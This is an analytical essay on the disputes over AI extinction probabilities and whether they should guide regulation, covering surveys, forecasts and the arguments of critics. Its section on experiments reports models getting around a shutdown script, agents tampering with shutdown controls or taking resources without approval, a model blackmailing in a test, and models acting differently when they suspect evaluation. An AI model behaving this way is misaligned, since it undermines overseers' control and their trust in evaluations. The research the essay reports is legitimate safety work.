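# How critics contest AI extinction probabilities in fights over regulation

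## The extinction estimates and how they are used in policy arguments

An extinction estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity. Researchers, heads of AI companies, survey organisations and forecasting groups have published estimates ranging from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%. Advocates of stricter regulation cite them as a reason for governments to act quickly. Critics want lawmakers to disregard them, and their complaints fall into five groups: the forecasters made the numbers up; the numbers are too unreliable for policy; extinction by AI is science fiction; talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, such as fraud, discrimination, unsafe products and sexual deepfakes; and the warnings serve the interests of the companies that issue them.

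Probabilities of everyday risks usually come from counting past cases. An insurer pricing a driver's policy looks at past accidents among similar drivers, a set of cases that statisticians call the reference class. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, so the estimates are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something given what they know.

### What p(doom) means

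People in the AI industry call such a number their p(doom), after the mathematical notation for a probability. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains it as a best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, and warns that speakers disagree about what counts. Some mean literal extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The broader term "existential risk" also covers both human extinction and a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

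Extinction estimates differ in the period they cover as well as the event they describe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) reprints his post. A month later Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of everyone dying at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), but set no deadline. The two could hold the same view despite the fivefold difference in their figures, because a steady 10% risk per decade adds up to 50% after about 66 years.

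Estimates are also harder to compare when they depend on different conditions. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) recounts that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety research nonprofit, once spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Christiano's estimate covers the period after human-level AI arrives, whereas Williams's three years start now. Turning Williams's number into an unconditional forecast would require knowing how likely Williams thinks regulation is. If the answer were an even chance, and regulation cut the risk to 10%, the unconditional forecast would be 40%. Christiano's more recent warning, reported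 in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), was of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which billions of people might survive.

Journalists can blur these differences without misquoting anyone. Scribner's article on how AI could kill everybody includes a chart in which experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. The chart draws on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

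The table lists recent estimates by individuals, with the event and conditions as each source reported them. One entry comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Time span or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | August 2026 | 10–20% | "doom" | none reported | Scribner |
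| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Newport |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported | The Jerusalem Post |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
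| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | reported September 2026 | 10–25% | "catastrophic outcome" | none reported | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | reported September 2026 | 99.99% | "doom" | none reported | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026 | about 50% | everyone dies | none; from smarter-than-human AI | Irving |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | reported October 2026 | about 80% | AI kills everyone | none reported | Alexander |

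Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and now runs an AI company, declines to put a number on the probability of AI doom but considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Surveys of AI researchers

The people in the table volunteered their estimates and chose which question to answer, whereas in a survey the organizers set the question. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts contacts people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The four rounds had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, respectively. AI Impacts published the results of the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according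 to 1,580 researchers*.

The central question, in its general form, is how likely future AI advances are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Alexander reports that in the 2024 round, over half of the researchers answered 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation.

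It is hard to tell whether that marks a rise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the same wording produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who saw it. (A minority with very high answers pulled the mean above the median.) Other respondents were randomly given one of two variants. One added a limit of a hundred years and also had a median of 5%. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. This is strange, because loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome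 as bad as extinction. Alexander does not say which wording produced "over half" in 2024. If it was the general one, the median at least doubled in a year, but if it was the one about control, little changed.

The press simplified the 2023 result by leaving out disempowerment, which is half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that January as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

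A second doubt is whether the people who answer are representative. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and 15% took the survey. If worried people reply more often, the median will be too high. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to limit this bias with a payment of about $50, repeated reminders, and an invitation that described the subject only as the future of AI progress. The strongest check is the median among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5%. This makes it very unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the headline number, but how the other 85% would have answered is unknown. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI researchers may also overrepresent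 people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

The estimate can depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers put an adapted version of the question to their audience, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience was self-selected, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years of AI progress had passed, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed. Language models give about 10% when asked the original question, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Because the models learned from human writing, their answer is better evidence of what people have written than of the risk.

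### The 2022 tournament and its successor

Survey respondents spend perhaps 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted several months. Specialists in AI and other fields made forecasts alongside superforecasters, people chosen for their measured record of accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. Participants wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, and those who succeeded won money. Since nobody could receive a prize after extinction for having predicted it, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

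The two groups ended far apart on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two critics of such forecasts, gives the spread:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The typical AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did, and a quarter of the experts put the probability at 12% or higher. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, and the organisers reported that few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Both groups also made their forecasts before GPT-4 and later developments, which is a reason to be careful about treating 0.38% as a current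 estimate.

The institute now runs a standing panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the plan, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the panel considered a disaster in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The forecasters answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

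| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's estimates are for a catastrophe that could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive, not for extinction, and the 10% figure applies only if progress is rapid. Comparing it with the tournament's 3% therefore doesn't show that experts have become three times as worried. The panel also compares two futures, which is closer to what a government needs to know than a single number. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

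### From the estimates to a demand for regulation

The most famous statement of the case for action has no probability in it. In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety gathered signatures from AI experts and public figures for a single sentence: reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short because, as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The extinction estimates supply what the sentence leaves out, namely how large the risk is supposed to be. With them, the argument runs:

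1. People who know the technology give extinction, or something close to it, a sizeable probability.
2. The loss would be total, and nobody could repair it afterwards.
3. Therefore governments should act now, before proof arrives.

The argument from extinction estimates to regulation relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction corresponds to 800 million expected deaths. The superforecasters' 0.38% still gives about 30 million, more than enough to justify a good deal of regulation, and counting future generations would add to the total. At one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, and AI becomes one hazard among many. The argument can therefore hold even if forecasters disagree widely, but not if their estimates are too high by several orders of magnitude. Critics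 say that scoring rules, the formulas that grade forecasts against what happened, cannot detect errors of that kind. These critics dispute the 10% estimate but accept the reasoning that follows from it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society.

Getting from the second step to the third requires two assumptions. One is that regulation would lower the risk. Only the reduction counts as a benefit, however large the risk is. Lowering it from 10% to 9%, for example, would save 80 million expected lives. Williams's figure has this assumption built in, since it describes a world without regulation or a slowdown. Many researchers seem to share it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey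 in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

The other assumption concerns who bears the burden of proof. Advocates of regulation say that waiting for proof of an extinction risk would mean acting too late. Their opponents answer that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them a justification they can examine.

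The five objections dispute different parts of the argument. Critics who say the numbers are made up reject the first step, because they think a feeling expressed as a percentage is not a finding about the world. Those who call the estimates too unreliable for policy accept that experts may sincerely believe them, but deny that the first step justifies the third, because they think governments should not impose costs on the basis of such beliefs. Critics who call extinction science fiction also reject the first step, but because they think the event is too far-fetched to deserve any sizeable probability. Those who complain of distraction reject the third step, because they want governments to focus their limited attention on present harms. Those who suspect the companies deny that the experts in the first step are honest, and expect the action in the third to end in regulatory capture, in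 which an industry, or a few firms in it, shapes the rules to its own advantage.

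## The objection that the numbers are made up and cannot be tested

Critics who call an extinction estimate made up may mean that nobody calculated the number, so the 10% in a warning like Hubinger's only makes it sound precise. Or they may mean that the claim that AI will kill everyone predicts nothing anyone could check before the disaster. Writers usually combine the two complaints, but the complaints need different answers, because a forecaster can guess the probability of something easy to check, such as rain tomorrow, or use a careful formula for a claim that no observation will ever test.

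### A number without a method

A few days after Hubinger's post, Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that even an agreed method would have no data to work with, because there are no past extinctions to count. In her view, averaging many experts' answers doesn't help, because it only combines baseless numbers into one. She says the number is backed only by the reputation of the person who gives it.

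Shendruk quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030". Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years implies only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the claim. This doesn't damage the argument about method, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks the number is meaningless, because the number must mean something to be misstated.

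There is little dispute that p(doom) has no standard method of calculation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that takes extinction seriously, acknowledges this. Each estimate reflects one person's judgement of when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope. One could estimate such factors separately and multiply them, but each input would still be a guess, and the result depends heavily on those guesses. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that smarter-than-human AI arrives this century, 50% that its goals then conflict with ours, and 25% that it then kills everyone. The product is 10%. A somewhat more worried person (90%, 70% and 50%) gets about 32%, and a somewhat less worried one (60%, 30% and 10%) gets about 2%.

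Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that AI researchers have data, for example on how often AI systems deceive people in laboratory tests, but no model that leads from those data to a probability of extinction. It contrasts this with two cases in which estimates could be tested. In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could redo the sum, and the next year's records would have exposed a bad answer. An epidemiologist who guessed in early 2020 that COVID killed 10% of those infected would soon have had to give up that figure, because hospital data were coming in and tested models connected them to deaths.

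The institute also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that even a personal probability depends on how one classifies the event. Extinction by AI might count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each classification suggests a different probability. Scott Alexander had offered a partial answer in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One can reason as people ordinarily do about new things, starting with a low probability because most technologies do not destroy the world, then raising it because AI is more likely to do so than, for example, a new way of cracking walnuts. How far to raise it is still a matter of judgement, and judgements differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

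### What a probability means for an event that happens once

A number without a method can still describe how someone would bet, so the critics who go further and call it meaningless are mistaken. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if people land on Mars before 2050. There are no past Mars landings to count, but a person who would buy the ticket for up to $20 and sell it for anything more is treating the chance as 20%. That number can be wrong in at least one way, by conflicting with the person's other bets. If the same person would also pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if nobody lands by then, the pair costs $110 and pays exactly $100. Philosophers call a guaranteed loss like this a Dutch book. To avoid it, the two prices must add up to $100, and similar bets yield the other basic rules of probability.

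People can bet on extinction if the worried person gets the money first, since nobody could collect afterwards. A sceptic hands over $100 today, and the worried person repays it with a premium in ten years if the world is still there. Leaving interest aside, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept repaying up to $111, because a 90% chance of paying $111 costs about $100 on average. Someone who puts it at 50% should accept repaying up to $200. The two beliefs therefore lead people to act differently, but such bets would be a poor way of measuring them. A 10% risk over a decade adds only about 1% a year to the fair repayment, and ordinary differences in interest rates would hide an effect that small.

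Probabilities for one-off events can also be useful. Alexander imagines an oil trader who wants to know whether the US president will be impeached and consults Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. The team gives a probability of 17%. Every impeachment is different, but about 17% of the things to which the team gives that probability happen, so over the years the trader will do better with its numbers than with random ones. If someone objects on principle to calling such a number a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

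Alexander answers the complaint that AI is too poorly understood for numbers with an example of three coins. The first is fair, the second is biased but you don't know which way, and the third may not be a coin at all, but some process with two outcomes that a stranger has labelled heads and tails. The right probability for heads is 50% each time, although you know far more about the first than about the third. A probability measures how likely each outcome is but not how much the speaker knows, so listeners have to ask about that separately. Most listeners don't ask. Cosmos Institute points out that a television viewer who hears a strategist give even odds of AI destroying humanity will take the figure for a measurement.

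The institute accepts that personal probabilities can be consistent with one another, but objects that consistency is easy to achieve. A p(doom) of 50% and one of 95% both pass the betting test, and no observation will settle which is better. The institute also argues that if a p(doom) is only a rough guide, as some people call theirs, they should stop putting it into expected-value calculations, and if it is a serious input to policy, it must meet the standards for one. I would put less weight on this dilemma than the institute does, since one can run a calculation over a range of rough numbers and see whether the answer changes. But the institute is right about consistency. The betting test shows that Hubinger's 10% means something, but gives no reason to think it accurate. Samotsvety's 17% deserves some weight because the team has answered hundreds of questions that later resolved.

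All of this applies equally to people who give a very low number. Cosmos Institute reports that the investor Marc Andreessen puts the risk at 0%, which it calls a logical impossibility. A probability of 0% breaks no rule of logic, but no evidence could raise it. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the new evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero. Nobody calculated 0.01% either. Alexander argues that a person who knew nothing about AI would have to say 50%, so anyone who says less is relying on knowledge, such as the fact that technology has not killed us yet. (The 50% is debatable, because a person equally ignorant of four possible fates for humanity would start at 25%.) Technology's record is a good reason for a lower number, but choosing how much lower takes the same unaided judgement that critics object to in Hubinger.

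### The demand for a testable hypothesis

The complaint that the extinction claim itself is untestable became prominent in 2023 with *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay Andreessen published through a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He called the position of people who fear extinction non-scientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that danger was getting close, and said the only reply he usually got was that he could not prove extinction wouldn't happen.

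*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of optimists' and pessimists' reasoning about AI, breaks one critic's argument into premises. He holds that claims with no testable hypothesis are closer to religious speculation than to science, and that the destruction of humanity is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary proof. He concludes that the claim is unfounded because the people who make it offer nothing to test. This last step is doubtful, because a claim that nobody can test yet may be true, and the lack of a test is a reason for low confidence in either direction.

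Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will kill everyone, answered this kind of argument in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). In his parable, a salesman for a Ponzi scheme says that every investor who withdrew money has received 144% of it back after two years. A doubter says the scheme might or might not collapse within the next two years. The salesman replies that his own forecast is bold and easy to refute, while the doubter's fits any outcome. Yudkowsky's simplest reply is that if one person says a coin always lands heads and another says it is fair, the next flip could refute only the first claim, but that is no reason to believe it.

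The logic is correct, and it refutes the idea that "AI will be fine" is the more scientific position because it makes a prediction that is easier to prove wrong. But the coin and the Ponzi scheme are both easy to investigate. A hundred flips will expose a coin that always lands heads, and an auditor can examine the scheme's books. Yudkowsky's examples defend a single uncertain forecast, but they don't settle whether the theory of AI doom can be tested in a similar way.

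Ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against a low extinction forecast. Suppose a person is evenly split today between Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0%, and humanity is still alive in September 2036. That outcome had a 90% chance on Hubinger's view and a 100% chance on the sceptic's, so the person should move to 47% for Hubinger and 53% for the sceptic. Survival would be stronger evidence against a higher forecast. If three years pass without regulation or a slowdown and everyone is alive, a person who began evenly split between Williams's 70% and 0% should drop to 23% for Williams. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to confirm the forecast. Any useful test therefore has to come earlier, by examining the reasons behind the forecast.

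### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that those reasons cannot be tested either. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. Their stake in the answer is a reason to check their argument carefully, and they make it easy to check. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AIs built with anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to ours, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

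Barnett and colleagues begin with the lack of evidence. They say a theory about how AI training works should predict something about the systems we already have, and is otherwise "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. The book's central chapter relies on an invented company and invented aliens. Its online appendix does list real cases, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The three reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviors, and rare in chatbots, so such cases fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

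In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point rebuttal on an internet forum, S.K. answers that some AI quirks have no human counterpart, such as the fixation on spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. S.K.'s better point is that human drives are not reassuring either, since people with ordinary human drives have committed genocide. For extinction risk, whether an AI's motives are dangerous matters more than whether they are alien.

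The essay then points out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this, because a chatbot trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever is going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues object that a coworker's homemade cookies might also be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. S.K. replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, today's good behaviour is weak evidence for either theory.

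The essay says both that the theory predicts nothing about present systems and that present systems fail to do what the theory "would most naturally predict". These claims are in tension, because if the second is true, the theory is testable and has done badly. The essay's more careful version is that Yudkowsky and Soares adjust the theory after every surprise. On this account, they did not foresee that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards maintained that this had been compatible with their view all along. I think this complaint about their record of predictions is the essay's strongest point.

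Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet they came to love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target in the same way. Barnett and colleagues answer that selection can only alter the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think upbringing is a closer comparison, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. Experiments can test this part of the dispute, and not all the results favour the optimists. Cosmos Institute mentions the finding that further training on one narrow task can make a model misbehave much more broadly.

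Their last main argument concerns the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. The book argues that engineers can learn from their mistakes until an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, after which a single mistake is fatal. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line will be so sharp. They argue that AIs will spend time in a middle range, like Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. During that time, companies can find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This works only if the faults show up while the AI is still in the middle range. If a system behaved well until it was strong enough to kill everyone, companies would not notice its faults in time.

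The essay by Barnett and colleagues concludes that the case for doom resembles theology and is a poor guide for public policy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a copy was posted, objected that logical arguments are also evidence. The commenter added that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial. The objection is fair but limited. Logic can show that a disaster is possible, but justifying Yudkowsky's estimate of 95% or more requires knowing how likely each step is.

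### What experiments on AI models have found

The theory behind the warnings makes predictions about systems well short of superintelligence. Its central idea, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent can't achieve anything once it is switched off, and it can usually achieve more with more resources. The theory therefore predicts that capable AI agents will sometimes resist shutdown and take resources even when their instructions forbid it. Andreessen, who wrote that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, would presumably not expect this behavior.

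In the best-known test of shutdown resistance, researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to switch them off. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

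A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and all resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after being told this. More likely, the models had been trying to finish the maths problems, and the original instructions didn't make clear which task took priority. Thorstad adds that nothing in the experiment could have caused serious harm, and that most of the resistance came from a single model.

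Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed a test to avoid that kind of confusion. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to finish some analyses before its virtual computer was due to be switched off, and it could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it could cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval. The researchers ran each task in eight versions, two of which permitted the shortcut.

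The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. We would expect this pattern if models take a forbidden step because it is useful. But an employee in a hurry might do the same, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes an action, not its cause.

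The prediction that models would learn to tell a test from real use is better supported. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite studies in which leading models reasoned about being under evaluation and acted differently when they did. Good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if models can tell they are being tested, which weakens the argument that companies will find the faults as they go along.

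By 2026, tests had shown that the predicted behaviours exist but are uncommon, vary greatly between models and often disappear when the instructions are clear. This is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in the models tested so far, and some evidence for the weaker claim that agents will break rules that stand between them and a goal. It is almost no help in estimating the probability of human extinction, which also depends on whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that much of this is for other sciences to determine. If the danger is that AI helps someone build a lethal virus, whether such a virus is feasible is a question for biology, and AI safety researchers have not answered it.

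Some disagreements may also be impossible to settle by experiment. An optimist who expects powerful, independent AI agents by 2030 and thinks they will turn out well may make exactly the same predictions for the next few years as a pessimist who expects to die in 2035. In that case, nothing that happens before 2035 would show which of them is right, and this is as much a weakness of the optimist's theory as of the pessimist's.

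### Worried people who want to drop the number

Some of the people who fear AI most also want everyone to stop quoting p(doom). They mostly accept that one can put a probability on a unique event, but they say the number causes confusion. People can mean different things by "doom", and a single figure also hides what the speaker expects humanity to do. Suppose two people both think the risk is 50% without strict regulation and 5% with it. One is sure that governments will act and says 5%, while the other is sure that they won't and says 50%. They agree about AI and would vote for the same law, but a headline would make them look like opponents. The 5% even sounds like a reason not to regulate, although it is that low only because the speaker expects strict regulation.

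The same critics worry that an unconditional forecast encourages fatalism by making extinction sound like something to watch rather than prevent. They also worry about herding. When experts shift their estimates towards those of other experts, the average looks better supported than it is. And they think citing a number is bad advocacy because it lets opponents argue about the philosophy of probability instead of AI. Many would rather ask people why they are worried and what evidence has changed their minds. Defenders say that asking for a number gets a specific answer from researchers who would otherwise only call the risk "high". It also quickly shows whether two people put the risk at 50% or 0.1%, which often explains why they disagree about policy.

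The complaint about method is valid, because no one has a procedure for getting from what is known about AI to 10% rather than 1% or 30%. The defence of subjective probability is sound, but it does not provide such a procedure. The complaint that the claim cannot be tested is too sweeping, because researchers are already testing parts of the theory, and some of its predictions have done poorly.

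## The objection that the estimates are too unreliable for policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against basing policy on p(doom) estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, but they argue that no one can justify a particular figure, such as 10%, well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it.

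Their book *AI Snake Oil*, published two months later, was blunter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes them as calling the idea of estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence "not meaningful". The essay's position is easier to defend, because the betting argument gives p(doom) a meaning.

### Why a government needs reasons

A government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people affected, and it can get that explanation only from the forecaster. Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe readers an explanation, since they can ignore the odds, but citizens can't ignore a law. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. The government's duty to explain rests on what they call a core principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit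 freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

Their main example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run. The ban would immediately hurt the companies and users who benefit from such models, and many of them don't believe in the danger it is meant to protect them from.

A forecast could turn out to be correct and still fail this standard if the forecaster had no reasons that a sceptic could examine. The standard applies only to governments, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academics forecasting extinction or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

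### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Induction depends on which past cases count as similar. For a coin toss, earlier tosses are an excellent guide. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. Similar cases are harder to identify in politics. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone would have been the first of its kind, but could also count as a failed negotiation, a country leaving an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks such comparisons still help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they may help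 in politics, but consider extinction by AI far less like anything in the past. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They cannot learn from these cases whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things they need to know.

Even a large reference class may not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses the example of terrorism. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law, meaning larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate. Extending that trend until the death toll equals the world's population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes human extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal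 advises against taking this result seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the extrapolation adds seven more. The slope of the trend also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

A count of deaths caused by AI would be even less useful, because there are too few to establish a trend and the count would cover only existing systems. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models is low, and that he fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

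A good theory can make up for missing cases. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust contains it.

Asteroid impacts are the closest real equivalent among threats to humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large impacts happen without having seen one. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. This is also extrapolation, but the system is purely physical, so there is reason to expect the pattern to continue.

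Extinction by AI depends on technical progress and on the decisions of companies and governments, and nobody has a reliable model of either. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than those in the asteroid model. Even if it were right, it would not show whether people would lose control of the AI.

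Human decisions complicate the asteroid estimate as well. As titotal notes, scientists can calculate how often an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives, but not whether humanity would manage to deflect it. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that for asteroids, one can leave out human action and get the risk that a government has to deal with. For climate change, one can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, the reader argued, because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product that people will buy. A government therefore can't learn from an extinction estimate what would happen if it did nothing.

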